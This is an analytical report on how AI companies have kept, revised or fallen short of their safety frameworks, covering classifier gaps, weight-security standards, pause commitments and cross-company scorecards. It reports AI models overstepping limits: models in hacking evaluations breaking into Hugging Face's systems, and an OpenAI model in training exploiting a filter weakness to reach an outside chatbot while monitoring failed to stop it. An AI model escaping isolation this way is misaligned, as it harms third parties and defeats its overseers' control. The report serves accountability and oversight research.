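| Hugging Face | Evaluations were outside default monitoring | Reduced safeguards were deliberate | Enough survived to reconstruct the attack | None; OpenAI ran the test itself |

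In all of these cases, the blocking classifiers were absent, either by mistake or on purpose, and nobody had to defeat one. Making Anthropic's biological-weapons classifier harder to jailbreak in 2025 would not have protected conversations on the feedback platforms, because it wasn't running there. Companies and outside testers spend thousands of hours measuring how strong a classifier is, and these cases suggest that some of that time would be better spent checking where it runs.

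The boundary of the risk assessment is probably the most important cause, because it determined where people looked for the others. Once Anthropic had left the feedback platforms out, nobody preparing the assessment had a reason to ask about the platforms' flags, logs or vendors. Comparing logs would have helped only if the comparison included a count from the platforms. A simpler check, sending a harmless test request from an ordinary contractor's account, would have exposed the gap in May 2025.

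Some of the exceptions had a legitimate purpose. A hacking test requires a model that is willing to hack, and some red-teamers need one that will discuss weapons. Each such exception makes the remaining protections more important. In the hacking tests, the companies had removed one safeguard because they assumed isolation would hold, but they were not reliably checking that it did. Exceptions would be safer if they required stricter monitoring while they lasted. Anthropic's flag instead removed both the blocking and the records.

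Missing logs limit what anyone can learn afterwards. The search of the hacking tests worked because Anthropic had kept transcripts for months, even though it had not read most of them. The feedback platforms also had raw transcripts, and without them Anthropic could not say anything about those 133 million exchanges. If it had deleted them after 30 days to protect privacy, the gap would have lasted just as long and the company would have had almost no evidence about the harm.

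Suppliers played a part in all three of Anthropic's cases. The vendors screened their workers poorly, some contractors abused their access, and the evaluation partner misunderstood what kind of environment it was supposed to provide. A contract could forbid all of this and still not prevent it, so Anthropic would have to test the suppliers' side directly, for example by trying to reach an outside website from the partner's environment before each evaluation.

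### Why silence is weak evidence

These cases are public because somebody looked and then disclosed what they found. In the hacking tests, Hugging Face noticed an intruder and announced it, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. If the first attack had failed, Anthropic might still not know about incidents that go back to January.

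Anthropic encouraged other AI companies to do similar reviews of their evaluations. It also says it discloses failures like the classifier gap partly so other developers will check for the same problem. According to The Next Web, no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards when Anthropic's August report came out.

That silence could mean that the other companies have no such gaps, haven't looked for them, or have found them and not disclosed them. Suppose five of ten companies have a serious gap, and two of those five find theirs and publish it. Three of the eight silent companies, or 38%, still have a gap, which is only slightly lower than the 50% before anyone published. If only one of the five had published, the figure would be 44%.

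A company that discloses a deviation has departed from its commitments, but it has also shown that it can find such problems and is willing to admit them. Ranking companies by how few deviations they have published would therefore favor those that look for them least.

Even Anthropic's record is incomplete. Its August report includes a review of the misalignment chapter by an instance of Mythos 5 with access to internal documents and messages. The review objected that Anthropic had redacted one entire incident, which the model considered among the most informative about alignment, when it could have published a more abstract description. Anthropic called the criticism fair but still left the incident out.

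## Revised commitments and the record across companies

A company whose system falls short of its safety framework can fix the system or rewrite the framework. Either change can make the system conform, but only fixing the system changes how well it is protected. An assessor who reads only the current framework can't tell which happened, so the dates and wording of past revisions are part of the evidence.

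### The scope of ASL-3 security, May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) took effect on 31 March 2025. On 14 May, Anthropic replaced it with a version that no longer required the ASL-3 security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, on 22 May, the company released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time.

The summaries of the two versions don't show the change. In both, Anthropic promises to check that it is "highly protected against non-state attackers attempting to steal model weights", and the table of thresholds and safeguards is the same. An engineer who copies the weights to sell them is a non-state attacker, so the summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promises more protection than the detailed standard requires.

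If Anthropic's security had clearly met the old standard, the company would have had little reason to narrow the standard that week. More likely, its security fell short or Anthropic couldn't show that it was sufficient. Under the old wording, Anthropic might then have had to delay the release or find interim measures that gave the same assurance. The change could still be innocent, because it is hard to protect weights from people whose job is to work with them, and a company may learn how hard only when it tries.

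### The pause commitment, February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a "public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. Anthropic removed that sentence in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February.

GovAI notes that the new policy also drops Anthropic's commitment to write a case about misaligned goals for models that could replace its entry-level researchers, though Anthropic's Risk Reports may cover some of the same material. The policy also no longer lists cyber operations as a capability under assessment, and Anthropic gave no reason for the change. Six weeks later, Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release because the model was so good at hacking, although no threshold in the new policy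 required this.

In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate. This was already true, and the addition creates no obligation that Anthropic could breach. The policy still contains a commitment to delay, but only if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors. GovAI also points out that it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet its remaining unconditional commitments.

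### Competitor clauses

The old commitment always had an exception. A footnote in the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor heading for an imminent global catastrophe. In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to any case where a developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

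OpenAI introduced a similar clause in April 2025. Its 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower, whatever its rivals did. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

| Clause | What triggers it | What the company must do in return |
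|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency | Nothing that limits how far it can loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Invest significantly in making the case for US government action |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm the change, announce the adjustment, check that overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise and stay more protective than the rival |
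| Anthropic, 2026 | None needed, because the stronger safeguards are now recommendations for the industry | Try to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same |

OpenAI's trigger is the easiest to check because a release is public. Judging whether a rival is about to pass a threshold requires a forecast about work the rival keeps secret, and a company that wants to relax its own rules has a reason to predict that the rival will.

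OpenAI's conditions limit the clause less than they seem to. If its safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous requests and a rival released an equally capable model whose safeguards stopped 60%, OpenAI could drop to 70% and still be more protective. It could also argue that overall risk had barely changed, since anyone it failed to stop could have used the rival's model instead. The duty to announce an adjustment is more useful, because it makes a quiet reduction a clear breach. OpenAI does not appear to have announced an adjustment so far.

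Anthropic's 2026 clause is unusual because it can raise standards. It applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that a rival's safeguards work better. Anthropic could get such evidence about a rival's classifier by attacking the classifier. It could hardly get such evidence about how a rival protects its model weights, so the clause will probably do little to improve weight security.

### The argument over version 3.0

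Anthropic's main defence is that if it paused and less careful companies did not, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit".

Anthropic also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. It describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly. The company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

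Anthropic thinks it might be unable on its own to meet the requirements for more capable models. It cites RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining the higher levels loosely, but it rejected this because doing so would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy.

The two authors of the GovAI assessment, who speak for themselves and not for the institute, largely accept this defence. They consider three options for a company that can't build its safeguards in time:

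- It could keep the promise and pause, and so fall behind.
- It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would give it a reason to argue that its model added little risk even if it added a lot.
- It could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks.

They prefer the last option because they think a company should be open about its limits instead of holding on to promises it won't keep. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, but it improved, mainly because of the Risk Reports and the public roadmap of safety goals.

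Critics argue first that people relied on the old promise. GovAI acknowledges that many took the pause commitment as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU built on them. A researcher who joined Anthropic because of the promise, or a legislator who decided companies could be trusted to restrain themselves, can't take that decision back.

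Critics also object to the timing. A promise to pause is easy to keep while the models are weak, and it matters only when a company has a dangerous model and competitors close behind. Anthropic gave up the promise when, by its own account, its models had clearly approached some of the thresholds. If a company can change a rule as soon as it becomes hard to keep, the rule is closer to a forecast of what the company will do than to a commitment.

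The promise to pause might also have had effects that a report can't replace. Breaking it could have caused a scandal that led regulators to intervene, while pausing would have been a costly and therefore credible signal that the danger was serious. GovAI doubts that a Risk Report would get the same reaction if it called the risk unacceptable but justified deployment anyway. GovAI worries less about this than others do, partly because it never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

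The defence is more convincing as a reason to write a different policy in 2026 than as an excuse for the old one. Anthropic had already considered competition in 2023, when it mentioned competitors in a footnote. It could have put the condition in the main text from the start, so that nobody would have relied on an unconditional promise.

Anthropic could also have been honest while giving up less. GovAI suggests that it could have committed to a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its safety goals, or to getting the board's approval before deploying models above a certain level. Rivals could hardly force it to break such promises, and outsiders with access to its records could check them. GovAI also argues that a company that blames competition should push harder for regulation that binds everyone. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published an outline of such a law.

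### Two cases in which a framework slowed a company

ASL-3 is the best evidence that Anthropic's policy changed what the company built. Anthropic says the policy led it to treat safeguards as a launch requirement, and that it developed its input and output classifiers to comply with the deployment standard. The policy also required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. This rule worked as intended when Anthropic activated the protections without having established that its model was dangerous enough to need them.

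This is the company's own account, and Anthropic might have built classifiers anyway, as some other companies without an ASL-3 standard have built similar ones. The constraint was incomplete, because Anthropic had just narrowed the security standard and its classifiers did not run on the feedback platforms. Still, customers' traffic went through a safeguard that used the company's computing power and annoyed some users, and a policy that existed only for appearance would not have led to that.

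The other case is OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026. Press reports tend to treat it as one pause, but it had several parts with different causes:

| What OpenAI held back | When | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Models in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident in July; it then reviewed each use separately | The incident |
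| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The incident |
| Work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls | From 7 August | Astra might have Critical cyber capability |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August | New standards for training environments |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results.

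The Preparedness Framework clearly led to the restrictions on Astra. OpenAI concluded one night that it could not rule out Critical capability and announced this the next day. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that the framework had committed the company to pausing development at that threshold, and describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development because of safety concerns. The two-week training pause is weaker evidence that the framework affected OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI says the pause began after the Hugging Face incident, and no clause of the framework obviously required it. A company without a framework might have done the same after its models broke into another company's systems.

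OpenAI delayed Astra only briefly, releasing it 27 days after first saying that the model might be Critical. In the meantime, it trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. On OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The delay therefore produced at least one measurable improvement, though OpenAI chose the tests.

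On 18 August, while it was still holding Astra back, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety framework. Critics warn that companies will rewrite their rules when those rules start to constrain them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the existing framework dates from 2023. The announced changes would make the rules stricter, with more monitoring and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which makes this rewrite easier to defend than Anthropic's in May 2025. But OpenAI still hasn't published the new text, so nobody can check whether it includes these changes. In September, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and called full safety cases "an aspirational north star".

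In both cases, the company had to act when it couldn't rule out the danger, and complying was manageable. Anthropic describes the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable, and OpenAI lost a few weeks. No company appears to have permanently given up a model because of its framework, and Anthropic dropped its pause commitment before finding out what it would have to sacrifice to keep it.

### Pauses that no framework required

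Companies have since slowed down more than their written commitments seem to require. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It found a weakness in the internet address filter and used it to consult an outside chatbot, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days while it strengthened their isolation.

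The incident also tested an August rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't clear a serious alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. An automatic stop had failed, which confused the staff. If this was a highest-priority alert, OpenAI missed its own deadline by about two hours. Outsiders can tell only because OpenAI had published the deadline and later published the times of these events.

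In November, OpenAI added that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Anthropic also slowed down, nine months after it dropped its commitment to do so. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one from November to January. It is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and set up computers that better protect model weights. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. The company says it was not responding to any particular danger.

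In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that companies need to slow down. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He defends the company more broadly by appealing to a "Race to the Top", in which good practices at one company pressure the others to adopt them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to do the same. He considers even the best current practices "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think a contest to match them is worth the acceleration.

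These pauses weaken the claim that dropping a promise leads directly to worse behaviour. But they don't replace the promise, because Anthropic can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, and customers or regulators who want to know what it will do in 2027 have no commitment to hold it to. Amodei hopes to formalise the new measures over time.

A company can also fall short of a promise without editing any document. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for independent evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access doesn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the scheme as meeting its commitments under the accord AI companies signed at the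 White House, and didn't mention the pledge.

The terms support his reading. Evaluators get the access each assessment needs, which is narrower than an employee's. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, but it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The arrangement is still useful, and OpenAI calls it a first phase, so it could grow into what Altman promised.

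### Scores across companies

Individual cases can't show how companies compare, so researchers have graded many of them against a common list.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the companies that made eight commitments to the US government from 2023 onward. They broke each commitment into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the text of published frameworks against criteria drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collects evidence about each company for its AI Safety Index and asks outside experts to grade the company.

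| Study | Sample | What it measured | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2025 | 16 companies | Conduct that companies had publicly disclosed | OpenAI highest at 83%; average a little over 50% |
| Framework evaluation, 2025 | 12 companies | Documents, on 65 criteria | 8% to 35% |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | 8 companies | Documents, answers to a survey and some outside test results, on 35 indicators | C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, D+ or lower for the rest |

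The White House study comes closest to measuring whether companies keep their commitments. It also has an advantage over any study of safety frameworks, because companies can't rewrite the White House commitments. But it measures only the conduct that companies disclose. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of the required measures, so a company with excellent security that it kept secret would get the same score as one with none.

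The framework evaluation doesn't measure practice, so a company could quickly raise its score by adding detailed promises and keep that score while breaking them. Low scores are still informative, because if a company hasn't written down how much risk it accepts, nobody can check whether it stays within that limit. The evaluation also found that a company that combined the best parts of all twelve frameworks would score only 52%, so differences between companies can't explain most of the missing points.

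The AI Safety Index uses the broadest evidence, but its grades depend partly on what companies choose to tell its panel of experts. When the Index gave Anthropic a C+ in December 2025, the company's biological-weapons classifiers had been off on its feedback platforms for about seven months. Anthropic didn't know this, so the panel had no way to find out.
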